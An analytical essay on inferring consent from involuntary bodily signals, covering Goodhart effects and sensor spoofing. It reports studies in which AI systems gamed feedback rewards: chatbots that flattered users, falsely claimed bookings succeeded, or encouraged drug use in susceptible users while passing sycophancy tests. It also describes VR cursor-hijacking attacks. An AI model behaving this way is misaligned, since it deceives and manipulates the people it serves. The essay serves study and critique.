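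Real readings are not independent. If a user's heart is beating fast now, it will probably be beating fast a second later, so the second reading adds little to the chance of a false positive. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming readings follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between readings | 1 reading | 20 readings | 60 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
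| 0 (independent) | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 34% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The eye cameras in Wei and colleagues' headset measured the pupils 7,200 times a minute, but this gives a system far fewer than 7,200 separate chances because measurements taken a moment apart are closely related. The system gets more separate chances by also measuring skin conductance, which is less closely related to pupil size, and by taking readings days apart, since a coffee drunk today has little effect on a reading next week. A regular customer of the virtual shop would eventually supply dozens of nearly independent readings.

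Correlation between readings concentrates false positives in fewer users without reducing the total. Among users with no interest, 20 readings produce an average of one false positive per user. If the readings are independent, about two-thirds of these users have at least one, and those who do average 1.6. At a correlation of 0.5, only a third have any, but they average about three. Their repeated positives look like confirmation, even though a single cup of coffee may have caused them all.

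The company could compensate with a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% over 20 independent readings, it would have to cut the rate for each reading to about 0.26%. It would then miss more users who really were interested, so a seller who profits from every recorded "yes" has little reason to do this.

### Making someone want something

A system can manufacture a signal without changing whether the person wants what is offered. For example, a cliffhanger may make a user's heart jump while they still have no interest in the subscription, and asking them would reveal this. A system can also manufacture the desire itself, so that the person really does want the offer. Asking won't reveal the problem then, because the user will truthfully say they want it.

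If the company charges someone on the basis of a manufactured signal, it takes money without authorisation. If it manufactures a desire instead, the user may go on to say "yes", which is a real answer, so any complaint has to be about how the company brought about that answer.

Suppose a false heartbeat persuades the user that the premium plan excites them. They subscribe, enjoy it for a year and recommend it to friends. It is not obvious that the company has wronged them. Many of our desires come from other people. A woman who takes a reluctant friend to the opera may give him a lifelong love of it, and it would be odd for him to resent this. If the user has no regrets either, objecting on their behalf can seem fussy.

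The user's contentment may not be independent evidence, though. If the app keeps falsely telling them that their heart rate jumps whenever they open it, their contentment comes from the same feedback that produced the original desire. It would be stronger evidence if it lasted after the false feedback stopped.

People can also wrong someone without making them worse off. If a neighbour secretly copies a woman's key and cleans her kitchen while she is out, she may be delighted. She can forgive him, but her delight doesn't mean he had permission to go in. Unlike this woman, the user chose to enter the shop and put on the headset, but agreeing to look at some products doesn't cover being lied to about their own pulse.

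The company also used the same trick on everyone. If 60 of every 100 customers it persuaded this way end up pleased, the other 40 have paid for something they regret. The company couldn't have known beforehand who would be pleased, so those who were pleased were lucky. They are also the ones the company is likely to hear from, since the others have cancelled.

One way to distinguish the opera case from the heartbeat case is by whether the person would still be content if they knew how their desire had arisen. The opera lover knows and doesn't mind. The subscriber's desire began with the false belief that the premium plan made their heart race, and they might feel cheated to learn that the sound was a recording.

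This test doesn't settle every case. Forced viewing need not involve a false belief, so a person who learns about it may be annoyed and still prefer the face they saw for longer. After a year, the subscriber may have found things they like about the plan. If they hear the whole story and still want to keep it, the desire is arguably their own by then, but that doesn't excuse the original lie.

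## Why does trusting involuntary signals over words create more ways to manipulate?

If a favourable reading, such as a faster pulse, can start a subscription, the company that runs the virtual shop has a reason to produce one, and so does an advertiser who earns a fee for every interested customer. In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can act on it to change its output. A shop that goes by the user's words already has an attack surface, because someone can mislead the user or swap the labels on two buttons. Letting bodily reactions override those words adds the user's heart, pupils and sweat glands, the sensors that measure them and the software that interprets the readings.

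The argument that this makes people easier to manipulate runs as follows.

1. If a signal decides who pays, people will try to control it.
2. Involuntary signals are hard for their owner to fake but easy for others to cause.
3. The owner often cannot notice a false signal, correct it or withdraw it.
4. So a system that lets these signals overrule words has a channel that others can write to and the owner cannot guard.

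### A reading that decides who pays

Nobody gains by tampering with a fitness watch's pulse reading if only the wearer sees it. If that reading could start a subscription at ten dollars a month, a seller could make the sale by startling the wearer with a loud noise at the right moment. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe similar incentives wherever decisions depend on data. For example, borrowers open or close accounts to improve their credit scores, and website owners adjust their pages to rise in search results.

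The attacker also has to gain more than the attack costs. Few people would build a device to speed up one stranger's pulse if they gained only ten dollars from it. But a program that plays a startling sound costs hardly more to run on a million headsets than on one, so an attack can be worthwhile even if the gain from each person is small.

### Hard to fake, easy to cause

Being hard to fake is a good reason to trust a signal when the worry is that its owner might lie. Gupta, Ding and Gao, in *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, studied people who help someone else get back into a locked account. When an attacker coerced the helpers, their skin conductance fluctuated involuntarily. A victim forced by a robber to say the right words still can't stop their palms from sweating.

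In the virtual shop, the seller has a stronger motive to deceive than the user does, and the seller can trigger reactions that the user can't fake. A loud bang, for example, will raise the user's pulse. Users who can't control their pulse at will can't bring it back down, so they can't correct the false reading.

| | A spoken answer | An involuntary reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user produce it at will? | Yes | Seldom |
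| Can other people produce it in an unwilling user? | Sometimes, by deception or pressure | Often, with a noise, a light or a film |
| Does the user know it has happened? | Nearly always | Often not |
| Can the user withdraw it? | Yes, by saying something else | Only by waiting for the body to settle |

People can influence some involuntary signals, for example by running on the spot to raise their pulse or taking a sedative to lower it. They also notice some reactions, such as a pounding heart, but may not realise that the system is using them. Wei and colleagues warn that even people who know about the sensors may not realise this.

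People who notice that something is wrong may also misidentify the cause. *Is It Real?* (2026), a paper on attacks in mixed reality, describes earlier experiments in which researchers manipulated what people saw and heard in a headset. The participants reacted more slowly and blamed the oddities on a malfunction. A user who thinks the headset is faulty has no reason to suspect that someone is trying to sell them something.

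Research on pulse-based logins seems to count against the claim that outsiders can easily produce these signals. Some watches could recognise their owner from the shape of each heartbeat, and *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) argues that copying a live signal from several wrist sensors at once is far beyond ordinary attackers. It proposes extra checks, such as flashing the sensor's lights in an unpredictable pattern and testing whether the wrist moves slightly with each beat. Simpler systems may be easier to fool. *Hiding Your Signals* (2022) describes how to extract a person's pulse from a video of their face and use it to get past a pulse-based login.

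An attacker who wants to log in as someone else has to reproduce that person's heartbeat. In the virtual shop, the right person is already wearing the sensor, so the attacker only needs to make that person's heart beat faster. A startled user would pass every one of these checks, which verify that the pulse is real and belongs to the user but can't determine why it sped up.

### Who could reach the signal

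The company that runs the shop is in the best position to attack, since it already controls the scene and the sensors. It also keeps the records that a user would need in order to complain.

Advertisers may have nearly as much access. An ordinary web page confines an advert to its own frame, but WebVR, which shows virtual reality in a browser, did not. In *AdCube*, Lee, Lee and colleagues tested what a dishonest advertising service could do with code running in a WebVR scene. Seventeen students played a game in which they had to find animated ghosts and select each one by turning their head to hold a cursor on it for 1.5 seconds. The hostile code hid the real cursor and drew a false one beside it, so when a student put the false cursor on a ghost, the real one rested on an advert.

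The researchers had told the students not to interact with the adverts. The attack still made all 17 select at least one of the seven, and 15 selected at least three. People move their heads deliberately, but this case is close to one with an involuntary signal because the system treated a steady look as a decision, and third-party code changed what the look landed on.

*Shadowed Realities*, by Mukherjee, Mohamed and colleagues, tested a wider range of deceptive designs on 100 people in browser-based virtual and augmented reality. The site itself could use some of the designs, and outsiders such as advertising services could use others. Most went largely unnoticed and still achieved their aims, although the effects varied with the design and the application.

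Another app on the headset could also interfere. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) warns that an attacker could trick a user into installing a malicious app, then exploit published research on how far software can distort what people perceive before they notice. The paper is about steering people's bodies, for example to make them hurt themselves, but an app that can do this can presumably also startle them. *Is It Real?* mentions an attack called Inception, which copies an entire virtual-reality interface and places the copy between the user and the real one. Whoever ran the copy could choose what the user saw while the shop was taking its readings.

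Someone who tampers with the sensor doesn't need to affect the user. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) attacked three programs that estimate heart rate from tiny colour changes in a video of the face. They placed a small coloured light under the chins of four people, just out of the camera's view, and varied its colour at a rate they chose. The changes were hard to see with the naked eye.

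| Program | Average error without the light (beats per minute) | Average error with the light | Time for which the reading was closer to the attacker's target than to the true pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.9 | 29.8% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.69 | 5.9% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.82 | 93.0% |

The attack made POS useless but hardly affected CHROM, probably because CHROM filters out some of the false signal. Some of the errors look worse than they would in a realistic attack, because one of the four target rates was 300 beats per minute, outside the normal human range. The light also had to be very close to the face, which would be difficult to arrange in someone's home. An attacker who could alter the video itself would not need a light. On recordings of 11 people, Speth and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and RPNet's reading was closer to their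 target than to the true pulse 99.9% of the time.

Speth and colleagues designed these attacks using their knowledge of RPNet's inner workings. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) explain that attackers don't need such knowledge. An attacker can buy a copy of the product, feed it many inputs, train an imitation on its outputs and look for inputs that fool the imitation. Those inputs will often fool the product too. Wu and colleagues say systems that read emotions are among those at risk.

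### When the evidence becomes a target

Even if the readings are informative at first, they become less so as people learn to produce them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, now known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways this happens. In causal Goodhart, a measure is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a system that rewards length will get longer answers that are no better. Using pulse to measure interest has the same flaw, since the sudden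 bark raised every shopper's pulse without selling any dog food. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure, as a company does if it plays the bark to record more interest.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 users have declined the subscription and that 10% of them really want it. Some favourable signal, such as a raised pulse, appears in 70% of those who want it and 30% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user with the signal wants the subscription is

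(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 21%

The signal doubles the probability, but it would still be wrong about four users in five. Now suppose the system plays a thriller just before taking the reading, and the signal then appears in 95% of users who want the subscription and 90% of those who don't.

| | Signals from the 100 who want it | Signals from the 900 who don't | Chance that a user with the signal wants it |
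|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody induces the signal | 70 | 270 | 70 of 340 (21%) |
| The system induces it | 95 | 810 | 95 of 905 (10.5%) |

The signal now raises the probability that a user wants the subscription only from 10% to 10.5%, because nearly everyone shows it. If the company still relied on its old data, it would estimate 21%. If it also let the signal override a refusal, it would charge 810 people who didn't want the subscription, compared with 270 before. New data would correct the estimate, but the signal would still barely distinguish users who want the subscription from those who don't.

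Frankel and Kartik model this loss of information. They assume that a decision depends on some reading *x* with a weight β, and that the reading is

*x* = η + *m*βγ

Here η is what the reading would be without manipulation, *m* is how easy the reading is to manipulate, and γ is each person's ability to manipulate it. If β is zero, there is no reason to manipulate the reading, so it equals η. As β rises, γ accounts for more of the differences between people's readings. If η and γ vary equally and independently and *m* is 1, η accounts for 80% of the variation in readings when β is 0.5, but only half when β is 1. In the model, people manipulate data about themselves. In the virtual shop, other people manipulate the user's readings, but the arithmetic is the same if γ stands for how hard those people try.

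A decision-maker could respond by repeatedly re-estimating how much weight to give the reading. In Frankel and Kartik's example, this process settles at a weight of 0.7. They show that a decision-maker who commits to a lower weight, such as 0.6, makes more accurate decisions, because people then have less reason to manipulate the reading. Sticking to the lower weight takes some discipline, since the cleaner data will seem to justify a weight of about 0.75.

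This result supports giving the readings less weight, but not ignoring them. It also assumes that the decision-maker wants to be accurate, and the shop may not want that. The reason to give a reading no weight against a refusal is still that the shop needs the user's permission.

Extreme readings deserve particular suspicion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors follow a bell curve, but when very large errors are more common than that, pushing the measure as high as possible can harm the goal. Pulse readings may well have these large errors. If a system waited for the user's fastest pulse of the day, that pulse would be more likely to come from running upstairs than from wanting a subscription.

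### Either one or both

The harm a corrupted signal can do depends on how the system combines it with the user's words. Under an either-suffices rule, the system proceeds if the user says "yes" or the signal looks positive. Under a both-required rule, it proceeds only if the user says "yes" and no signal indicates distress or confusion.

Suppose that trickery, pressure or a mislabelled button makes an unwilling user appear to say "yes" 10% of the time, and that their signals wrongly look favourable 30% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the system proceeds without the user's agreement is

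either suffices: 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 37%

both required: 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

The errors may not be independent, because a company that controls the whole scene can influence a user's words and pulse at the same time. The last column of the table assumes the greatest possible overlap, where the signal is wrong whenever the words are.

| Rule | Failures if the errors are independent | Failures if they overlap completely |
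|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 10% | 10% |
| Signal alone | 30% | 30% |
| Either suffices | 37% | 30% |
| Both required | 3% | 10% |

However their errors overlap, a system that needs only the signal or the user's words to act will act when it shouldn't at least as often as one that uses the signal alone, while a system that needs both will do so no more often than one that uses words alone. An attacker can corrupt whichever is easier under the first rule but has to corrupt both under the second. The sensor makes the same mistakes under either rule, so the extra failures come from letting the signal override the user, not from measuring it.

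Measuring involuntary signals can still do harm if the shop also uses the readings to choose its arguments. It may then get unwilling users to say "yes" 15% of the time instead of 10%, and the both-required rule would fail 4.5% of the time. The rule therefore limits the damage from feedback but doesn't remove it.

### The price of requiring calm

The both-required rule makes the opposite mistake more often, by blocking people who really do agree. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* explains this trade-off for identity checks. Suppose one test wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, and a better test makes each error once in 1,000. In 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the better test alone makes 200 errors. If users must pass both tests, the system accepts only one impostor but rejects 1,099 genuine users, which is more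 than five times as many errors in total.

The same could happen with consent. Suppose that 30% of users who want the subscription look distressed or confused when they accept it. A system that relied only on words would serve everyone who accepted, but one that also required calm would turn away that 30%. Being refused a subscription is a nuisance, but the patient who was terrified of needles would go without her vaccination.

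In *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance*, Gupta and Gao built a security system that unlocks a file only if the right person speaks the password while their skin conductance matches its usual calm pattern. They simulated coercion by showing participants a horror film and pressuring them to admit to damaging a laptop. In tests with 39 participants, the system wrongly accepted other people or stressed users in 6% to 15% of attempts at most settings, and in up to 22% at others. It wrongly rejected calm users in no more than 4.5% of attempts.

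Gupta and Gao expect their method to reject more genuine users who are sad, angry or happy, but they did not test this. They suggest using it on cockpit doors, so that hijackers couldn't force a flight attendant to open one. The door would also stay shut for an attendant who was terrified because both pilots had collapsed. Attackers might also be able to get around the sensor, since the researchers mention that skin lotions can change the reading and that a sedative might calm the victim.

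Requiring calm also lets attackers block a choice by causing distress. Suppose the user asks to cancel the subscription and the shop applies the both-required rule to cancellations. The avatar bursts into tears, the user's pulse jumps, and the system won't process the request while they seem upset. An outsider, such as a rival company, could do the same with an advert that sets off an alarm just as the user is about to buy something. The damage is smaller if distress leads only to a pause and a question, as with the frightened patient.

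### People can manipulate words too

Defenders of bodily signals can reply that words aren't secure either, and Lee and colleagues' other cursor experiment supports them. Sixteen students used hand-held controllers to shoot at monsters in a virtual-reality game. The hostile code added a hidden second cursor that pointed behind them, so every shot could also click an advert they couldn't see. All 16 clicked at least one advert, and 15 clicked at least two of the three. They pulled the trigger deliberately each time, but the code changed what their action did.

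This is a good reason to distrust a single click, but it doesn't support an either-suffices rule. Suppose words go wrong 30% of the time and signals only 10%, independently of each other. The either-suffices rule then fails 37% of the time, compared with 30% for words alone. Adding another way to get a "yes" can't remove any of the false ones the system already accepts.

With these figures, though, a system that ignored words and relied on the signal alone would fail only 10% of the time. If words are this unreliable and signals this secure, there is a real argument for trusting the body. But the signal would probably become less reliable once money depended on it. In the thriller example, the system raised the share of unwilling users who showed the signal from 30% to 90%.

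Users can also catch some of the false answers made in their name. If they noticed and reversed more than two-thirds of them, words would fail less than 10% of the time and be more reliable than the signals. A user who finds an unexpected charge can say that they never agreed to it, and the company would have to produce the recording or the click. If the company instead cites an accurate reading, such as a pulse of 110, the user can't deny it. They would have to prove that something else caused it, and the company may hold the only record of what the headset was showing at the time.

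## Would a system learn to do this without being told to?

Someone at the company presumably thought of having the virtual shop play a thriller just before taking a reading, but a system could also learn to do this by trial and error. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. If the reward is based on a customer's bodily reaction, training favours whatever produces that reaction.

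Wei and colleagues' headset chatbot only followed an instruction to adapt, and it started over with each participant. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so what worked on one customer shapes what later customers hear.

### Three messages and a pulse

Suppose the avatar has three replies for a user who is hesitating over the subscription. The company rewards it with the rise in the user's pulse over the next ten seconds, counted in tens of beats a minute, so a rise of 8 beats earns 0.8. After each round of conversations, the training software updates the chance of each message:

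new chance = old chance × *e*^reward, divided by the total for all three messages

The figures in the table are invented, and each round uses the message's average reward.

| Message | Average rise in pulse | Users glad of their decision a month later | Chance at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the price and how to cancel | 1 beat | 80% | 33.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
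| Compliments the user's taste | 3 beats | 60% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Sounds an alarm and says the offer ends in ten seconds | 8 beats | 30% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 99.2% |

The alarm wins because it raises the pulse most. The formula doesn't include how users feel a month later or any intention to frighten them. The engineers may have meant well if they mistook a fast pulse for delight. If they had used the share of users who were glad a month later as the reward, the same formula would have given the honest explanation an 88% chance after ten rounds. But each round would have taken a month instead of the seconds needed for a pulse reading.

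Training can only reinforce what the system has tried. An avatar with three fixed scripts could never learn to use alarm if nobody had written it into one of them. A language model words its replies a little differently each time, so some will happen to sound more urgent than others, and each round of training can make its replies more urgent.

### Rewards taken from faces

Researchers have used people's reactions as training signals for years, usually to make machines more pleasing or easier to teach. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) worked with a program that draws simple sketches of things such as cats and crabs. A pilot with seven people suggested that viewers who looked contented also rated a sketch more highly (a correlation of 0.58). The team then recorded 28 people's faces by webcam as they looked at 334 sketches. One neural network learned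 to predict the facial reaction to a sketch, and another learned to alter sketches so that the predicted reaction was happier. Like reinforcement learning, which the team suggested as an extension, this method favours whatever changes the viewer's expression in the desired way.

In a blind comparison, people preferred the retrained program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. Only 79 people gave these ratings, about 59 each, so the evidence is weaker than if each rating had come from a different person. In a separate test, the new sketches also made people look more amused and less sad.

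The facial signal was messy because some people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. The retrained program seemed to have learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. People tend to return a smile, so some of the happier reactions may have been induced signals, although viewers also said they preferred the sketches.

Jaques and colleagues argued that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. This is plausible only as long as satisfying people is the easiest way to get them to express satisfaction.

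*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 17 people watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for collecting a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, and nobody told them to teach it anything. The researchers trained software to infer from viewers' faces and head movements which of these events had just occurred. Ten new people then each watched the taxi for one session while it adjusted its driving to their reactions. It did better than random driving, a low bar, in nine of the ten sessions.

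The taxi could only drive around a grid, so it had few ways to make viewers smile other than earning them money. A talking avatar can also joke, flatter and alarm. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method by recording people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, then using the recordings to make the messages more persuasive.

Later work has applied similar rewards to conversation. *RLVER* (2025) trains a language model on an emotion score from 0 to 100, which a simulated user updates after every reply. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user react to several alternative replies and rewards those that leave it in a better mood than the others. Both rewards come from simulated users, not from measurements of a human body. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relates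 recordings of blood oxygen in real people's brains to how well an AI agent is performing.

Companies have also taken up the idea. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* claims that its voice interface "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Contrary Research's *Hume AI* calls the technique "reinforcement learning from human expression". In Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming*, the company's founder, Alan Cowen, complains that "superficial human ratings" guide current AI and says he wants it to learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead. These are a company's descriptions of its own product and don't establish what the training does to users.

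### What happened with hearts and thumbs

The closest evidence of harm comes from systems trained on ratings that users give deliberately. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users can attach to its replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users.

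| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn, even in reply to gibberish. This was irritating rather than sinister, and nobody at Meta, which profits from holding users' attention, wanted it. It is one of the clearest cases of a chatbot learning unrequested behavior from real users' reactions.

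Hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more emotionally exposed. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. The separate safety reward had to counteract this.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

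The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Such a problem can also get through testing. People who tried the update early seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

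Users can like conversations that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

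The ratings fell well below average when the conversation contained signs, often expressions of regret, that the chatbot had actually distorted the user's actions or value judgements. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked for Anthropic, could only observe these conversations, so they can't say how the same users would have rated a better reply.

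### Singling out the susceptible few

A system that learns from many people can also learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The small models had already had safety training from their developers, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

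In one setting, a booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. If users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

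The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and had the others reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the rest sensible answers.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose sound advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, the average approval is

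sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6%

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%

each group gets what it approves of: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90.0%

The gain from targeting is only 1.4 points, but training continues as long as any gain remains. A company watching average approval would notice very little. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem, because the model behaved normally except with the kind of user it targeted.

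Targeting requires some cue that distinguishes gameable users from the others. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted without that hint. A pulse or skin sensor could supply another cue.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety examples barely improved the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead.

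*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) again trains models on gameable users and concludes that safety training can increase or reduce harm, depending on how researchers design the setting. Users who wanted encouragement gave lower rewards to hedged or evasive replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human preferences can amplify sycophancy. It says earlier studies left unclear whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the training method or both.

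A carefully built reward may do better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the chatbot. Choosing the replies the model scored highest did not much change how common such deference was.

### From thumbs to pulses

No experiment here trained a conversational system on real people's bodily signals and then checked whether it manipulated them. The inference from ratings rests on similarities between the two kinds of reward. Both come from the person the system is interacting with, so the system can raise its reward by influencing that person. Both arrive long before anyone knows whether the advice was good. People also differ in how they rate and in how their bodies react, which makes targeting possible.

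Coffee or a flight of stairs can change a pulse reading more than any sales pitch does, but these unrelated changes average out over many conversations. Suppose one message raises the pulse by one beat a minute more than another, and readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 beats. A company would need about 1,000 conversations per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. By the same standard, detecting Meta's 28% rise in hearts takes about 230,000 messages per version, because nearly every message gets no heart. A system can therefore learn faster from a noisy reading after every reply than from a clear signal that users rarely give.

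Some disturbances to the signal don't average out. Talking and standing up can both raise the pulse, so a system rewarded for a fast pulse might learn to ask questions that need long spoken answers, or to suggest that users stand up. Like the repeated goodbye, this would be a nuisance but hardly manipulation.

Delay causes a different error. If skin conductance rises three seconds after its cause, the training software may credit the wrong sentence. Cui and colleagues dealt with this by looking at video from before and after each event. *RLVER* instead scores the whole conversation with a final emotion score, but a system trained this way needs more conversations to learn which reply made the difference.

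The most important difference is that a rating is deliberate. Someone who presses thumbs-up has formed at least a hasty opinion of the reply, while a racing pulse may mean they are frightened, so arousal is a worse guide to the person's interests. Users can also withhold a rating, or give a thumbs-down when they regret what the chatbot led them to do, but a sensor keeps supplying rewards whether or not they approve.

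A system trained on a bodily signal would therefore probably learn to change that signal. It is much less certain that it would do so by manipulating people. That would depend on which signal the company rewarded, what the system could say, and whether a harmless method worked just as well.

An experiment could settle much of this. Volunteers would choose between two small gifts, then discuss the choice with a chatbot that could argue for either one. Researchers would train one copy of the chatbot on each volunteer's own pulse and skin conductance, and another on readings from a different volunteer. They would train a third copy on thumbs-up ratings and give a fourth no further training. No copy would be rewarded for changing a volunteer's choice.

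The researchers would stop the training, test all four copies on new people, and record who switched gifts. A week later, they would explain the experiment to everyone and ask who still stood by their choice. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because repeated training on real ones would be costly and, in settings like theirs, possibly unethical. In this experiment, small gifts would keep the stakes low, and a person could screen the replies before participants heard them.

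If the copy trained on people's own readings raised their pulses but did not change their choices, the fear of learned manipulation would look exaggerated, at least for that signal. If it also led more people to switch and later regret it than the copy trained on swapped readings did, the harm found with simulated ratings would extend to real biometric readings. The researchers would also need to check whether a few people accounted for most of the regret, since an average could hide this.

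## What is already in use, and what does the law forbid?

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies already sell software that reads faces, voices and pulses, and some have used it on customers. Most of these systems do much less than the avatar in the virtual shop. Many only record a score for a manager. Others pool people's reactions to choose one advert for everybody, and a few change the offer a single person sees.

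### Scores at work, coupons at lunch

Most examples of systems that only measure people come from workplaces. According to The Decoder, the insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices, and Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot called Patty that rates how friendly its staff are. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. A bad score could cost someone a bonus, but the software doesn't use the score to choose what to say next.

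Tools for sales calls come closer to a persuasion loop. In 2022 the software company Uniphore launched Q for Sales, which analyzes a buyer's face, voice and words during a video call and shows the seller how engaged the buyer seems. The seller closes the loop by deciding whether to change approach, but may miss this information, distrust it or feel uneasy about using it.

Two fast-food promotions let software choose the offer. *Mood de Mac*, a press release from McDonald's Portugal, describes one that ran from 6 to 24 June, apparently in 2024. Members of the chain's loyalty scheme opened its app and consented to a camera scan of their expression. The software matched the expression to an emotion and issued a discount coupon based on that emotion and the member's preferences. *McDonald's*, a case study by MorphCast, which supplied the software, says that sad customers were offered ice cream,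 for example, and happy ones chicken nuggets. MorphCast reports more than 330,000 camera requests and a completion rate of 93.53%.

According to the campaign's award entry, published by The One Club, an advertising organisation, 75% of the detected emotions were happiness. A program that labelled every customer happy would therefore have agreed with MorphCast's three times out of four. The "sales lift" in the entry is a 24% rise in the app's monthly users compared with the same period in 2023, which isn't a measure of sales. A discount probably draws people to an app with or without emotion detection, and none of these accounts compares the campaign with coupons handed out at random. As described, the system also stopped after one step, without checking whether the ice cream had cheered anyone up or trying something else if it hadn't.

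Burger King did something similar in Brazil. Software scanned a customer's selfie, rated their hangover from one to three, and gave a bigger discount for a higher rating (RetailWire, *Burger King Taps Facial Recognition for Hangover Promotion*, 2023). Unusually, this gave customers a motive to fake the signal. In *Facial Scanning by Burger King in Brazil* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalled writing in 2000 that people would queue to trade a DNA sample for three free Big Macs.

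| System | What it reads | What the reading changes | Whom it adapts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife's call monitoring | Agents' voices | A record of how the agent sounded | Nobody |
| Webcam tests of adverts | Many viewers' faces | Which advert the company runs | A group, between campaigns |
| Mood de Mac | One customer's face | One coupon | One person, once |
| Q for Sales | A buyer's face, voice and words | What a human seller says next | One person, in real time |
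| The avatar in the virtual shop | Pulse, pupils and gaze | What the software says next | One person, in real time |

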